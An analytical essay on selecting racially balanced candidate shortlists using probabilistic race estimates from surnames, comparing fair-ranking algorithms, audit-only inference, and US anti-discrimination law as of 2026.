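No algorithm could meet the theorem's guarantee in this pool. With δ = 0.04, the theorem allows the true count to miss its limit by at most 8,002, and the stated failure probability is still negligible. But any 100,000 people chosen without knowledge of race will include about 15,000 Black candidates, give or take a few hundred, which is 10,000 too few.

The balance guarantee still holds if the denoised program has a solution, because the algorithm picks its shortlist without seeing anyone's race, so the result on counts applies to it. The failure probability falls by half, to 2p·exp(−δ²n/3), because the proof no longer applies that result a second time to the ideal shortlist.

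A weaker claim about utility also holds. The follow-up paper by Mehrotra and Vishnoi states that its results on counts require a ranking that is independent of the true groups, and it compares its method only with rankings that meet slightly tighter limits with high probability. The same reasoning works for shortlists (own calculation). If a shortlist can be chosen without knowing the races, and its chance of meeting the true limits is greater than 2p·exp(−δ²n/3), then its expected counts must be within δn of those limits. Otherwise, it could meet the limits only if its actual counts differed from its expected counts by more than δn, which is too unlikely. The shortlist therefore satisfies the denoised program, so the method's shortlist has at least as much utility.

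This comparison is more useful for a platform, because all its alternatives also have to work without race records. In the pool of 1,000,000, no such comparison is possible, because no shortlist drawn up without race records has a realistic chance of including 25,000 Black candidates. The platform can then conclude from the lack of a solution that the target is out of reach with these probabilities, and that it must lower the target or get better data.

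### A bonus in proportion to probability

The solution to the relaxed program has a simple form, which makes the method easier to explain than its derivation suggests. Attach a price λ(g) to each expected member of group g and a price μ to each place on the shortlist. Once these prices are deducted, candidate i contributes:

wᵢ − [λ(1)q(i, 1) + λ(2)q(i, 2) + … + λ(p)q(i, p)] − μ

A general theorem about linear programs guarantees that there are prices at which the best shortlist also maximises the sum of these contributions, with no further constraints. The decision about each candidate can then be made separately. Anyone whose contribution is positive gets a place, and anyone whose contribution is negative does not. The platform therefore chooses candidate i if:

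wᵢ − [λ(1)q(i, 1) + λ(2)q(i, 2) + … + λ(p)q(i, p)] > μ

Each group has a Lagrange multiplier in the program, which adjusts the scores of its likely members. The multiplier is positive for a group that would otherwise exceed its upper limit, which lowers those scores, and negative for a group that would otherwise fall short of its lower limit, which raises them. It is zero for a group strictly between its limits. The candidates with part of a place in the relaxation are among those whose adjusted score equals the cutoff μ.

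In the two-type pool, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and δ = 0, the rule comes to this (own calculation):

score + 0.286 × probability of belonging to the minority > 0.914

A candidate with a 0.6 chance of belonging to the minority needs a score above about 0.743 to be chosen, and one with a 0.05 chance needs about 0.900. The bonus of 0.286 is also how much the total score falls for each additional expected minority member. Replacing the lowest-scoring chosen candidate who has a 0.05 chance with the next-best candidate who has a 0.6 chance lowers the total score by 0.157 and raises the expected minority count by 0.55 (0.157 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.286).

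Research on fair classification, where a program makes a yes-or-no decision about each person, arrived at rules of the same form. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, showed that with two groups, the most accurate classifier under a fairness constraint adjusts each person's cutoff according to their probability of belonging to one of the groups. The weight on that probability is the difference between two multipliers, one for an upper limit and one for a lower limit, so it can be positive or negative. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) also adds a correction built from estimated group membership and a set of weights. Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, extended the result to any number of groups, including combinations such as race and sex,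 and to several definitions of fairness. These papers constrain rates across a whole population rather than filling a fixed number of places, so their weights differ from those for a shortlist. In all three, though, the best adjustment when group membership is uncertain is a weighted sum of probabilities.

The rule removes much of the practical reason for assigning labels. An auditor who has the scores, the probabilities and the few group bonuses can recompute every decision except ties at the cutoff. Two applicants named Smith with the same score also get the same adjusted score, whereas random or joint labels could put them on different lists. If the bonus for Black candidates is 20 points, every Smith, whether Black or white, gets about 4.6 of those points, because the rule gives each a 23% chance of being Black.

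The score adjustments depend on who applies, however. If more applicants with distinctively Hispanic surnames apply, the bonus for being Hispanic will usually shrink, which may change the adjusted scores of earlier applicants. A platform therefore cannot publish fixed adjustments in advance unless it accepts that the expected number selected from each group may move away from its target.

### Probabilities that take the score into account

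The utility claim failed because the ideal shortlist depends on information about race that the probabilities leave out. The guarantee of balance can fail in the same way if scores are related to race and the probabilities don't account for scores. Mehrotra and Celis therefore require probabilities that take each candidate's score into account.

Bayes' theorem gives the size of the correction, with the score taking the role that the address has in BISG. Suppose a top score is half as common among Black candidates as among everyone else and, among people of the same race, surname has no bearing on score. A Smith's chance of being Black is 23% before anyone looks at the score. For a Smith with a top score it is:

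0.228 × 0.5 ÷ (0.228 × 0.5 + 0.772) = 0.13

A platform that chooses 100 top-scoring Smiths and uses the surname table alone will expect 23 Black candidates and get about 13 (own calculation).

Much of the earlier work on noisy group records used error rates for whole groups. In *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes*, Celis, Huang and colleagues (2021) assume that a person in one group has a fixed, known chance of being recorded in another. If 90% of minority members and 80% of majority members have correct records, 100 people, 40 of them in the minority, will have about 0.9 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 48 minority records. Working backwards from 48 gives (48 − 20) ÷ 0.7 = 40, the true number. Celis and colleagues do the same for any number of groups by inverting a table of error rates, then apply their fairness constraints to the corrected figures. This works because their classifiers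 do not use the recorded group to make decisions about a person.

A selector who uses the records to choose people needs the reverse probability, the chance that someone with a minority record really belongs to the minority. That chance depends on who is being considered, even when the error rates are the same for everyone. With the same error rates and a pool that is 40% minority, 75% of minority records are right. But suppose minority members make up only 10% of the top scorers, perhaps because the scores are biased against them. Among those top scorers, the share of minority records that are right is:

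0.1 × 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.33

If the platform picks 50 top scorers with minority records and 50 with majority records, the pool-wide figures suggest that about 41 of the 100 belong to the minority, but the true figure is about 17 (own calculation).

Mehrotra and Celis tested this weakness by simulating the selection of 100 people from 2,000 candidates, with proportional representation as the target. The 37% of candidates who were Black had lower scores on average. They flipped each candidate's recorded race with a probability that they raised from 0 to 0.5, and compared the expected-count method with a group-level version that used only the average reliability of each record. With accurate records, every method had a fairness score between 0.94 and 0.98. As errors increased, the group-level version fell towards 0.74, the score of a shortlist chosen on utility alone, while the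 expected-count method stayed above 0.94.

The group-level version ended up there because, when the chance of an error is 0.5, the record gives no information about race and every candidate has the same 37% chance of being Black. Any 100 candidates then have an expected count of 37, which is the target, so the constraint rules out nothing and the candidates with the highest scores are selected. In the two-type pool of the previous section, the group-level version did about as well as the full method because scores there were unrelated to group.

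The full method had a large advantage in this test, though. To calculate its probabilities, Mehrotra and Celis took 2,000 other candidates whose race they knew, sorted them by score into 20 bins of 100 and used the share of Black candidates in each bin. This calculation did not use the flipped records, so errors in them unsurprisingly did little harm. A platform with no record of anyone's race has no such sample. In their surname experiment, the simulated incomes differed by race but the probabilities came from surnames alone, so those probabilities did not meet the method's own definition.

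A platform may not need exact probabilities for every combination of name and score. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness*, studied what estimates of group membership must satisfy for someone else to train a fair classifier with them. For equal selection rates, they found that the estimates only need to be right on average within each set of people that one of the available decision rules would select. They call this property multiaccuracy, and it can hold even when the group is hard to predict for any one person. For the bonus rule, this means that for any prices and cutoff the platform might use, the average estimated probability of being Black among the people chosen should equal the share of them who are Black.

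Someone still has to know the true race of a sample of people to fit such estimates. Diana and colleagues assume that one party has this information and passes only the estimates to those selecting candidates. A platform could take on both roles by asking a random sample of past applicants to state their race. The sample would need enough high scorers, since an estimate that is right on average for all applicants can still be wrong for those who reach the shortlist.

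## Keeping inferred race out of the selection

An applicant's surname changes their chance of a place whether a platform counts labels or adds up probabilities. In *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021) advise developers not to give inferred demographic data to fair-ranking algorithms unless the inferences are extremely accurate, but they don't give a numerical threshold. Their tests used re-ranking, which Olulana and colleagues later found more robust to inference errors than methods that build fairness into a model's training.

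### What wrong labels did to simulated and real rankings

Ghosh and colleagues tested DetConstSort, a re-ranker from LinkedIn, because they wanted an algorithm that a real platform relied on. According to *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, by Behzad, Devic and colleagues, LinkedIn instead deployed DetGreedy, another algorithm from the paper that introduced DetConstSort, to balance results by gender.

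In the simulations, each racial group had 1,000 people with random scores. The re-ranker had to produce a list of 300 with a set share for each group, such as 10% white, 20% Black and 70% Asian. Ghosh and colleagues tried six targets at label accuracies from 0.1 to 1.0, with 100 runs of each combination. Fairness fell roughly in proportion to the labeling errors. The usual measure of ranking quality barely changed, so a platform that monitored only quality would miss the problem.

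Some re-ranked lists were less fair than lists with no re-ranking. One reason is that the lowest accuracies are worse than guessing, which is right a third of the time for three equal groups. With a target of 70% Asian, ranking by score alone gives a list that is about 33% Asian. Labels that are 80% accurate raise that to 59%, while labels that are 10% accurate lower it to 20.5%, because most people labelled Asian then belong to another group (own calculation). If errors affect every group equally and labels are more accurate than guessing, re-ranking in this simulation should on average move each group's share towards its target. Real errors are less even, and the tools Ghosh and colleagues examined tended to label members of minorities as white.

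They then re-ranked three public lists: 3,251 chess players by rating, 3,308 startup founders by the early funding they had raised, and 1,115 equestrians by rating. The target for each combination of race and gender was its share of the full list. People had stated their own gender, but their race was decided by a majority of three crowd workers who looked at photographs, so "true" race here means perceived race. For the inferred labels, they used three tools that predict race from names, one that predicts gender from names, and one that predicts both from faces.

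Among the chess players, re-ranking with inferred labels was much less fair than re-ranking with the true ones, and with one name-based tool, EthCNN, it was less fair overall than not re-ranking at all. Among the equestrians, inferred labels gave results much closer to those from true labels, although most of the tools left Asian men under-represented. The founders' list was nearly fair to begin with, so re-ranking had little to correct.

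### How Hispanic men lost places

EthCNN labelled 15 white men and two Asian men in the chess data as Hispanic, and three Hispanic men as white. After re-ranking, Hispanic men had a smaller share of the top places than they had on ratings alone.

The re-ranker guarantees each group a minimum number of places, but these minimums add up to nearly the whole list, so each one also works as an approximate maximum. Suppose Hispanic men are due 12 of 300 places and nine would qualify on ratings alone. Three of the nine are labelled white. The other six are labelled Hispanic, as are 17 men who are not Hispanic. If all 17 also have ratings high enough for the list, 23 men are competing for 12 places. If each has the same chance, about three of the six get in. Even if the three labelled white keep their places, the number of Hispanic men on the list falls from nine to about six (own calculation; only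 the numbers of mislabelled men come from the study).

The errors affected other groups too. In the chess data, the name-based tools labelled some highly rated Asian men as women. The re-ranker counted these men as women already near the top, so it promoted fewer actual women, and women received less attention than in the original ranking. Among the founders, the tool NamePrism mislabelled three high-scoring Black men. To correct the apparent shortage, the re-ranker moved two low-scoring Black men to very high positions, which left Black men over-represented.

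These effects come from a few people on three lists, so they don't show how often re-ranking with inferred labels makes a group worse off. But shortlists are also small, so if a platform reserves 25 places for each group, 10 mislabelled high scorers can take 40% of a group's places.

### Whether probabilities answer the objection

All of this harm came from using labels. Ghosh and colleagues also considered algorithms that use probabilities to allow for uncertainty. They did not test one, but they raised two objections. The first is that such an algorithm is fair only on average over many rankings, with no guarantee for any particular ranking. They think this may be acceptable in online dating but not in a résumé search for hiring. The second is that nobody may be able to put a limit on an inference tool's error rate. Even with a measured error rate for each group, they argue, the algorithm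 would have to be designed for the highest one.

The objection about averages applies to the expected-count method, but less severely than its wording suggests, because the true shares on a long list are usually close to the expected ones. The point about planning for the worst group does not apply, because the method uses a probability for each person rather than an error rate for each group. But those probabilities have to be right, which may be harder to establish than an error rate.

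Mehrotra and Vishnoi replied with an experiment on the same chess data. In each of 500 trials, they drew 500 players at random and ranked 25 of them. They combined gender with race, which they reduced to white and non-white, and aimed for equal numbers from the four resulting groups. They took the probabilities from two name-based tools, one of which, ethnicolr, Ghosh and colleagues had also used.

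Their ranking method limits expected counts at every position on the list. They compared it with three label-based algorithms, including DetGreedy, and with the set-selection method of Mehrotra and Celis, whose selections they sorted by score. The table also includes their two other main tests. One uses a simulated pool like the earlier two-type pool, and the other uses image-search results for occupations in which over 80% of the images show the same gender. The table uses a version of the fairness score that checks the first five places, the first 10 and so on, with more weight on the top, so its results are not comparable with the fairness scores for unordered shortlists.

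| Test | Ranking method | Label-based methods | Set selection, then sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess players | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.53 or lower |
| Simulated pool | 0.81 | 0.68 or lower | 0.79 |
| Image search | 0.81 | 0.77 or lower | 0.70 or lower |

In the chess test, every method was fairer than ranking by rating alone. In the simulated pool, ranking by score alone reached about 0.75, so the label-based methods were less fair than that once the limits were strict.

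Set selection probably scored low on the chess data more because of the order of the list than because of who was on it. The method balances the 25 players as a set, but sorting them by rating then puts the groups with the highest ratings at the top. In the simulated pool, scores are unrelated to group, so sorting doesn't have this effect and set selection scores almost as well as the ranking method. The problem therefore matters mainly for platforms that show employers a ranked list rather than an unordered shortlist.

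The chess result weakens the case for keeping inferred race out altogether, since even crude labels from names improved the average balance on the same players. But it doesn't settle what happened to Hispanic men, whose loss came from EthCNN, a tool Mehrotra and Vishnoi didn't use. They also put Hispanic men in one group with Black and Asian men, so a gain for the others could hide a loss for Hispanic men.

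The targets also differed. Ghosh and colleagues wanted each group's share to match its share of the full list. Mehrotra and Vishnoi wanted half the places to go to non-white players, who made up 18% of the data. Selecting by rating alone is likely to miss the second target by much more, which leaves more room for a rough correction to help.

The rerun also supports the concern about unknown errors. Of the players the tools rated more than 75% likely to be non-white men, crowd workers identified only 31% as non-white men. The algorithm would therefore count 10 such players as at least 7.5 non-white men, when only about three are (own calculation). Mehrotra and Vishnoi deliberately left the probabilities uncorrected and expect calibration to help. Even without it, their method scored better than the alternatives, but its score of 0.67 is still far from balance.

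### Asking candidates for their race

Ghosh and colleagues would prefer to collect data on race directly, where that is lawful. Researchers generally regard self-reports as the best source. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024), a paper on measuring disparities in health care, calls them the gold standard but warns that many people do not answer and that those who do are often not a random sample.

Low response rates are a serious problem for a shortlist. If applicants responded at the same rate as LinkedIn's members, about 6%, the platform would know the race of 60 of its 1,000 applicants. Even if those 60 mirrored the whole pool, only about seven would be Black and three Asian. To fill 25 Asian places from self-reports alone, the platform would need answers from at least 25 of the 52 Asian applicants (48%), and if only 25 answered, all of them would get a place whatever their score (own calculation).

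Equal representation also gives applicants a reason to lie about their race. In the opening example, an Asian applicant has a 48% chance of a place and a white applicant has less than 4%. Mehrotra and Vishnoi mention misreporting as a common concern with self-reported data, and note that their method is not designed for strategic errors, which include reporting a false race to gain a place. A platform that collects self-reported race only to audit its results, and tells applicants so, removes most of the incentive.

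Asking candidates their race requires care. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the race categories on the form determine which groups can benefit, and that sorting people into official categories can reinforce the divisions behind the discrimination. They want designers to consider whether an algorithm should rank people at all if candidates are reluctant to answer or someone could misuse the data.

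They also ask whether self-reported race is always the right measure. Airbnb uses perceived race to study discrimination by hosts, because a host reacts to what a guest's name and photograph suggest. Similarly, if employers pass over applicants whose names sound Black, the race a name suggests may be more relevant than the applicant's own answer, and inferring race from names is a more direct measure than it first appears.

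Self-reported and inferred race can be used together. *De-Biasing the Bias* describes inference as a way to fill gaps while self-reports accumulate. LinkedIn combines the two in its audits.

### Using inference only to measure

A platform can also infer race for an audit and keep the results out of the selection. LinkedIn has an explicit rule against using a member's estimate to change how its AI treats that member, according to Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024) in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S*. Members can opt out of the measurement. The company also rejected a plan to infer race from the affiliations listed on members' profiles, because it would have meant assigning a race to individuals and because affiliations are unreliable evidence.

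As Osoba and colleagues describe, the system enforces the separation by dividing the data between a testing team, which holds the race probabilities, and a product team, which holds the scores and outcomes. Both teams encrypt their member identifiers in a way that lets them match records without seeing each other's lists. The testing team then computes weighted totals from the encrypted outcomes, and the product team decrypts only the totals. Beforehand, the system randomly changes some of the self-reported answers and removes near-certain probabilities, so that repeated tests can't expose an individual.

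Chasalow and colleagues note that race probabilities allow unbiased estimates of gaps between groups, but this depends on how the auditor uses them. Assigning each person a single race label can introduce bias. LinkedIn uses a weighted average, so someone with an 80% chance of being Black contributes 0.8 of a person to the Black average and a total of 0.2 to the averages for other groups.

Suppose half the applicants have an 80% chance of being Black and half have a 20% chance. The platform shortlists 10% of Black applicants and 20% of everyone else, whatever their names. In the likelier-Black half, it shortlists 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%, and in the other half 18%. The weighted averages are then:

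Black: 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 18% = 13.2%

everyone else: 0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 18% = 16.8%

The measured gap is 3.6 points and the true gap is 10. Assigning each person their most likely race would give a gap of 6. An auditor who knows that names make no difference among people of the same race can work backwards from 12% and 18% to the true rates of 10% and 20%. But the platform's scores might respond to names and not to race itself, so that everyone in the first half has a 12% chance of being shortlisted and everyone in the second half has an 18% chance. The shortlisting figures would be the same, but the true gap would be 3.6 points (own calculation). An auditor can't distinguish the two cases using only data on names and outcomes. Osoba and colleagues list bias in such estimates among the known limitations of BISG.

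Estimating the make-up of a shortlist raises a further problem because a tool's error rates may differ between all applicants and the people a search selects. In *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness*, Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues (2025) propose a correction that doesn't depend on classifying any individual correctly. They run the same search on a separate pool of people whose group is known, measure the tool's errors among the top results, and use those error rates to correct the estimated shares in the real results. A hiring platform could build the pool from users who volunteered their data.

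They use hiring as their example but tested the method on 6.5 million Wikipedia articles, which are public and numerous. With 10,000 labelled articles in the separate pool, their best version misjudged the gap between the share of articles about women and its target by 1.1 percentage points on average. Counting a classifier's labels was off by 1.4 points, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. The advantage was clearer with more than two groups. The approach looks promising for audits, but a recruiter is unlikely to have 10,000 past applicants of known race, and error rates for articles may be a poor guide to error rates for surnames.

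Outsiders can also measure this way. Behzad and colleagues collected LinkedIn search results for about 26,000 candidates across 78 queries between December 2024 and May 2025, without the company's permission. They inferred gender mostly from first names, and their labels agreed with manual ones for 95% of the 5,700 profiles they checked. Minority groups were under-represented near the top of many searches, even though LinkedIn had said in 2019 that it was re-ranking results by gender. Behzad and colleagues argue that some of this under-representation is hard or impossible to eliminate at the very top. For example, if a rule rounds each group's number of places down, a group with 10% of the pool is not guaranteed a place among the first nine (own calculation).

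An audit can reveal a gap but does not change who is selected. A platform that finds a gap can look for a biased test, drop a questionable criterion or advertise more widely. These steps may improve the next shortlist, and none requires using anyone's inferred race during selection. But when 68% of the applicants are white, even perfectly fair scores would produce equal numbers from each racial group only by chance.

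Inferred race can influence who is chosen even when the scoring formula ignores names. For example, a platform might try 10 such formulas and keep the one whose shortlist has the most balanced expected racial counts. Two applicants with the same qualifications would still get the same score, whatever their names.

### Selecting without any race data

Choosing on scores alone is the simplest way to keep inferred race out of the selection. As the surname experiment showed, the resulting shortlist can be far from racially balanced.

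Randomness can reduce the effect of the scores. The method in *Fairness in Ranking* (Kliachkin, Psaroudaki and colleagues, 2024) draws a random ranking near an existing one. The probability of drawing a particular ranking is proportional to e^(−θd), where d is the number of pairs of people whose order differs from the original. At θ = 0 every order is equally likely, and large values of θ leave the ranking almost unchanged. The algorithm can draw several rankings and keep the best one by any measure the user chooses.

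They tested shuffling on 1,000 people in a German credit dataset, ranked by loan size. The starting lists took age and sex into account, and the researchers treated housing status (renting, owning or living rent-free) as the unrecorded attribute. They compared shuffling with DetConstSort and two other methods that balance by age and sex. Their results suggest that added noise can improve the balance by housing status, but with some loss of ranking quality. In small simulations with two groups of five, shuffling helped a lot when the starting order was very unbalanced and hurt slightly when it was already balanced.

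The method suits someone who worries about groups that nobody has thought to record, but it is much less suited to choosing 100 people from 1,000. At θ = 0.5, one of the two settings in the credit test, a candidate moves by about three places on average, so the shuffle would replace fewer than two of the 100 people on the shortlist. At θ = 0 the selection is a lottery, so on average each group gets places in proportion to its share of the applicants. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the lottery would also lower the utility ratio to about 0.53 (own calculations). Shuffling can reduce the advantage that biased scores give a group, but it cannot produce equal numbers from an unequal pool.

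Methods that ignore race have done better in classification, where each person gets a yes-or-no decision and there is no fixed number of places. In Northeastern University's *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, a later study that Ghosh and Wilson co-wrote, some classifiers that ignored protected attributes performed about as well as those that relied on them. So did some classifiers that used noisy attributes but were built to tolerate the errors. This second finding is more favorable to using inferred data than their 2021 advice was.

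Leaving race out is harder when a language model ranks the candidates. These models can infer attributes like gender from names and pronouns without being asked to, so a recruiter who submits full résumés may unknowingly use inferred race or gender. Removing names takes away the most obvious clue, but schools, languages and club memberships can also be clues. Olulana, Murai and Rundensteiner (2026) examine this problem for candidates whose sensitive attributes are not recorded in *Can LLMs Rank Candidates with Missing Sensitive Attributes Fairly?*.

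Research on document search suggests that hiding an attribute from a language model may not make its ranking fair. In *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (2026), models reordered search results using only the text of each document. The rankings were consistently less fair with respect to attributes that the text often leaves out, such as geographical location, than with respect to gender or age. These attributes also differ in other ways, so missing information may not have caused the gap. Still, the result suggests that a recruiter who removes names from résumés should audit the resulting shortlists. Auditing them by race requires either self-reports or the same uncertain inferences from names.

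## The objection to choosing candidates by race at all

Some people think race should not decide who gets a place, and more accurate estimates of race would not resolve their objection. Others object to inferring race from a name at all, even for an audit. American employment law mostly reflects the first objection and European data protection law the second, so the same shortlist is subject to different rules in the United States and Europe.

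### Giving and withholding places by race

People who object to choosing candidates by race at all believe that every applicant is entitled to be considered as an individual. They think that leaving someone off a shortlist for being white wrongs that person just as leaving someone off for being Black does, whatever the purpose. When the Justice Department (2025) issued guidance on diversity programmes, Harmeet Dhillon, its head of civil rights, stated the principle as "every American deserves equal opportunity, regardless of race".

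Chief Justice John Roberts also argued in 2023, when the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, that university places are limited, so any advantage some applicants get from their race comes at the expense of others. Places on a shortlist are limited too. If scores in the opening example are unrelated to race, the top 100 applicants will include about 68 white people, while the balanced shortlist has 25, so about 43 white applicants lose a place because of their race (own calculation).

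Estimating race instead of observing it doesn't answer the objection, because the platform uses surnames only for what they suggest about race. Estimates may even strengthen the objection, since part of any bonus for Black candidates goes to white candidates who have surnames common among Black people, such as Smith.

Defenders of racial preferences reply that ignoring race is fair only if employers have treated everyone fairly in the past. An employer that shut Black workers out for decades and then starts ignoring race leaves the effects of that exclusion in place. *Trump Admin Wants to Make It Easier for White Men to Sue* (Covert, 2026) traces federal guidelines on voluntary affirmative action to employers who wanted to correct such practices. The guidelines required an employer to analyse its own record before it favoured anyone. The defenders' argument is good for an employer with that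 kind of record, but it gives little support to a platform that wants 25 people from each group for every job, whoever the employer is.

### Whether a shortlist is different from a job

Another reply is that the employer still picks the person it thinks best from the shortlist, and a more varied list only gives more people a chance to impress. For example, the National Football League's Rooney Rule has required teams since 2003 to interview minority candidates for head-coaching jobs, but teams may hire anyone.

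The strength of this reply depends on whether the list gets longer. If the list is fixed at 100 places, each person the platform adds replaces someone else, who then cannot be hired because the employer never sees them. The platform could instead keep the top 100 and add people until each group has at least 25. In the opening example, if it knew everyone's race, it would add about 10 Hispanic, 13 Black and 20 Asian applicants, for a list of 143 (own calculation). Nobody in the original 100 would lose a place, although each would face more competition.

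The 43 extra places would still be closed to white applicants, including one who ranked 101st. Someone who objects to withholding an opportunity because of race will object to that too. The reply is more convincing for recruitment, where a platform can advertise more widely and then judge all applicants the same way.

### Inferring race from a name

The second objection applies even if the platform never uses its estimates to choose anyone. A name can suggest a race that the person would not claim, and the platform never asks people how they identify. The sociologists Jeffrey Lockhart, Molly King and Christin Munsch call this "misrecognition" in a 2023 study of name-based tools, and they found that it affects some groups more than others.

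Guessing an applicant's race can be objectionable even when the guess is correct. The applicant may have deliberately left a question about race blank, and the platform has answered it for them. It has also created information that a later owner or a careless employee could use to exclude the people the platform meant to help.

The racial categories are themselves a problem. Roberts criticised the universities for grouping all Asian students together and for having no clear category for Middle Eastern students. A platform that uses census surname tables has to use similarly broad groups.

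Using probabilities answers part of this objection. Saying that someone named Smith has a 23% chance of being Black reports a fact about the surname and leaves that person's race open. This defence is weak for a surname like Xiong, which makes a person's race almost certain. Deleting the estimates after use, as LinkedIn does, reduces the risk of misuse, and letting people opt out gives them some say. Neither measure satisfies someone who thinks that only the person themselves should state their race.

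### Whether anyone can correct bias without estimating race

People who infer race reply that discrimination is very hard to find without some information about race. If a platform's test marks down Black applicants, nobody can tell from the scores alone. European Union legislators accepted this argument in the preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which calls detecting and correcting bias a substantial public interest because it protects people from discrimination.

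The argument is strongest for measurement, which needs only group averages. A sample of self-reports can sometimes supply those without any inference from names. Correction requires estimates of each person's race only if the platform adds points to some people's scores instead of dropping a biased question for everyone.

Correcting bias also doesn't lead to equal numbers. Suppose a faulty test scores every Black applicant in the opening example five points too low, and the groups are otherwise equally qualified. Restoring the points would give Black applicants about 12 of the 100 places, in line with their share of the pool (own calculation). The platform wants 25, so it needs another reason for the other 13.

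### Title VII and the 2023 admissions ruling

Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination in the United States, an employer may not refuse to hire someone because of race, and an employment agency may not "classify or refer for employment any individual on the basis of his race". A decision can violate the law even if race was only one of several motives. Title VII does not require anyone to give preferences to correct a racial imbalance.

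A hiring platform may count as an employment agency. Even if it doesn't, it may be liable as the agent of the employers it serves. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a discrimination suit to proceed against Workday, which sells software for screening applicants, on the theory that it acted as an agent of employers.

Title VII prohibits anyone who selects or refers candidates from adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race. Congress added this rule in 1991, after public employment offices had converted aptitude test scores into percentiles within each applicant's racial group. A platform that takes the best 25 people under each label does much the same thing, because each label has its own cutoff. The expected-count method adds a bonus for each group to the score. A recruiter's rating or a previous salary may not count as a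 test, but the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

The platform probably couldn't defend itself by arguing that it doesn't know anyone's race. In a 2015 case about a job applicant's headscarf, the Supreme Court held that liability under Title VII depends on the employer's motive, so an employer can break the law by acting on a suspicion about someone's religious needs. The case concerned religion, but the same reasoning suggests that a platform can break the law by acting on a 23% chance that a candidate is Black, if race is its reason for doing so.

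The argument that a shortlist is not a job is also weak under American law. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that a worker challenging a job transfer under Title VII only has to show some harm, not significant harm. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, applies the law to interview selection. Its *What to Do If You Experience Discrimination Related to DEI at Work* (2025) lists placement on candidate slates among the decisions that race may not influence, and the law firm Seyfarth notes that the agency's longer guidance also covers exclusion from a slate or pool.

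The 2023 admissions ruling rests on different laws, the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection for public universities and Title VI of the same 1964 act for private ones that take federal money. It restricts how a university chooses students but doesn't forbid counting them by race. A university that chose students to get equal numbers from each racial group would almost certainly break the law. The ruling doesn't decide what a private recruiter may do, but it has made courts and agencies more hostile to racial preferences generally.

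### The 2025 guidance and the changes of 2026

The Justice Department's *Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination* (2025) describes shortlists almost exactly like the platform's. Its examples of unlawful practices include requiring every interview slate to contain a minimum number of people from certain racial groups, and requiring a set percentage of finalists to come from "diverse" backgrounds. Organisations that use such practices could lose their federal funding.

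The memo also covers proxies, meaning neutral-looking criteria that an organisation picks because they correlate with race. One example is recruiting in particular areas mainly because of their racial makeup. Race probabilities from surnames are a more obvious case, since their purpose is to estimate race. On this reading, even wider advertising can be risky if the platform uses race to choose where to advertise.

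The memo's "best practices" are only suggestions, and the memo gives the department's view of the law, which courts can reject. Advancing Justice – AAJC's *What You Need to Know* (2025) describes a fact sheet in which civil rights groups made the same point about courts. According to the law firm Pillsbury, parts of the memo restate long-standing interpretations, but its treatment of diverse slates as presumptively unlawful is part of a shift in enforcement.

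Federal agencies went further in 2026. On 29 June the EEOC voted to withdraw its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. Employers could defend themselves by showing that they had relied on the guidelines in good faith, but DirectEmployers (2026) reports that this defence is no longer available for new actions. Djuric (2026), in *US federal*, explains that the agency's reasons included *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, a 2025 decision in which the Supreme Court held that Title VII protects members of majority and minority groups on the same terms. In August a final rule (Federal Register, 2026) also removed the regulations that had required federal contractors to take affirmative action.

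Two older Supreme Court decisions still allow some voluntary plans, as J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* points out. In the 1979 case, an aluminium company had reserved half the places in a training programme for Black workers, whom craft unions had long excluded from skilled jobs. The plan would end once the Black share of those jobs at the plant matched the local workforce. In the 1987 case, a county agency considered sex as one factor in a promotion. The platform's rule has none of the features that led the Court to uphold the training programme. It applies to every job, has no end date and aims at equal numbers regardless of the makeup of the local workforce.

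The EEOC is also pursuing organisations it suspects of favouring minorities. Covert reports that it has sued the *New York Times* and a Coca-Cola bottler on behalf of white men. In November 2026, *EEOC sues for documents from law firm internship program* (Ward, 2026) described a suit for records from Sponsors for Educational Opportunity, a group that helps young people into careers. Like the hiring platform, the group helps people reach employers.

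### Measuring disparities in the United States

None of these rules forbids a platform from estimating how many Black applicants reached its shortlists. Title VII gives it a reason to check. Under the law's disparate impact doctrine, a practice that disproportionately harms one racial group can be unlawful without any intent to discriminate, unless the practice is job-related and necessary for the business.

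The federal government no longer wants to enforce that part of the law. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal opinions to the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact is unconstitutional. Its argument repeats the first objection. According to the Justice Department, the EEOC's guidelines made employers liable for unequal outcomes whatever their likely intent, and so pressured them to discriminate by race. The EEOC had already stopped investigating disparate impact cases, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal opposed that decision, citing the biases AI hiring tools can contain. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion lacks the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) stresses, so rejected applicants can still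 sue.

Official race data may also become scarcer. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the reports in which employers, unions and schools give it workforce figures by race and sex.

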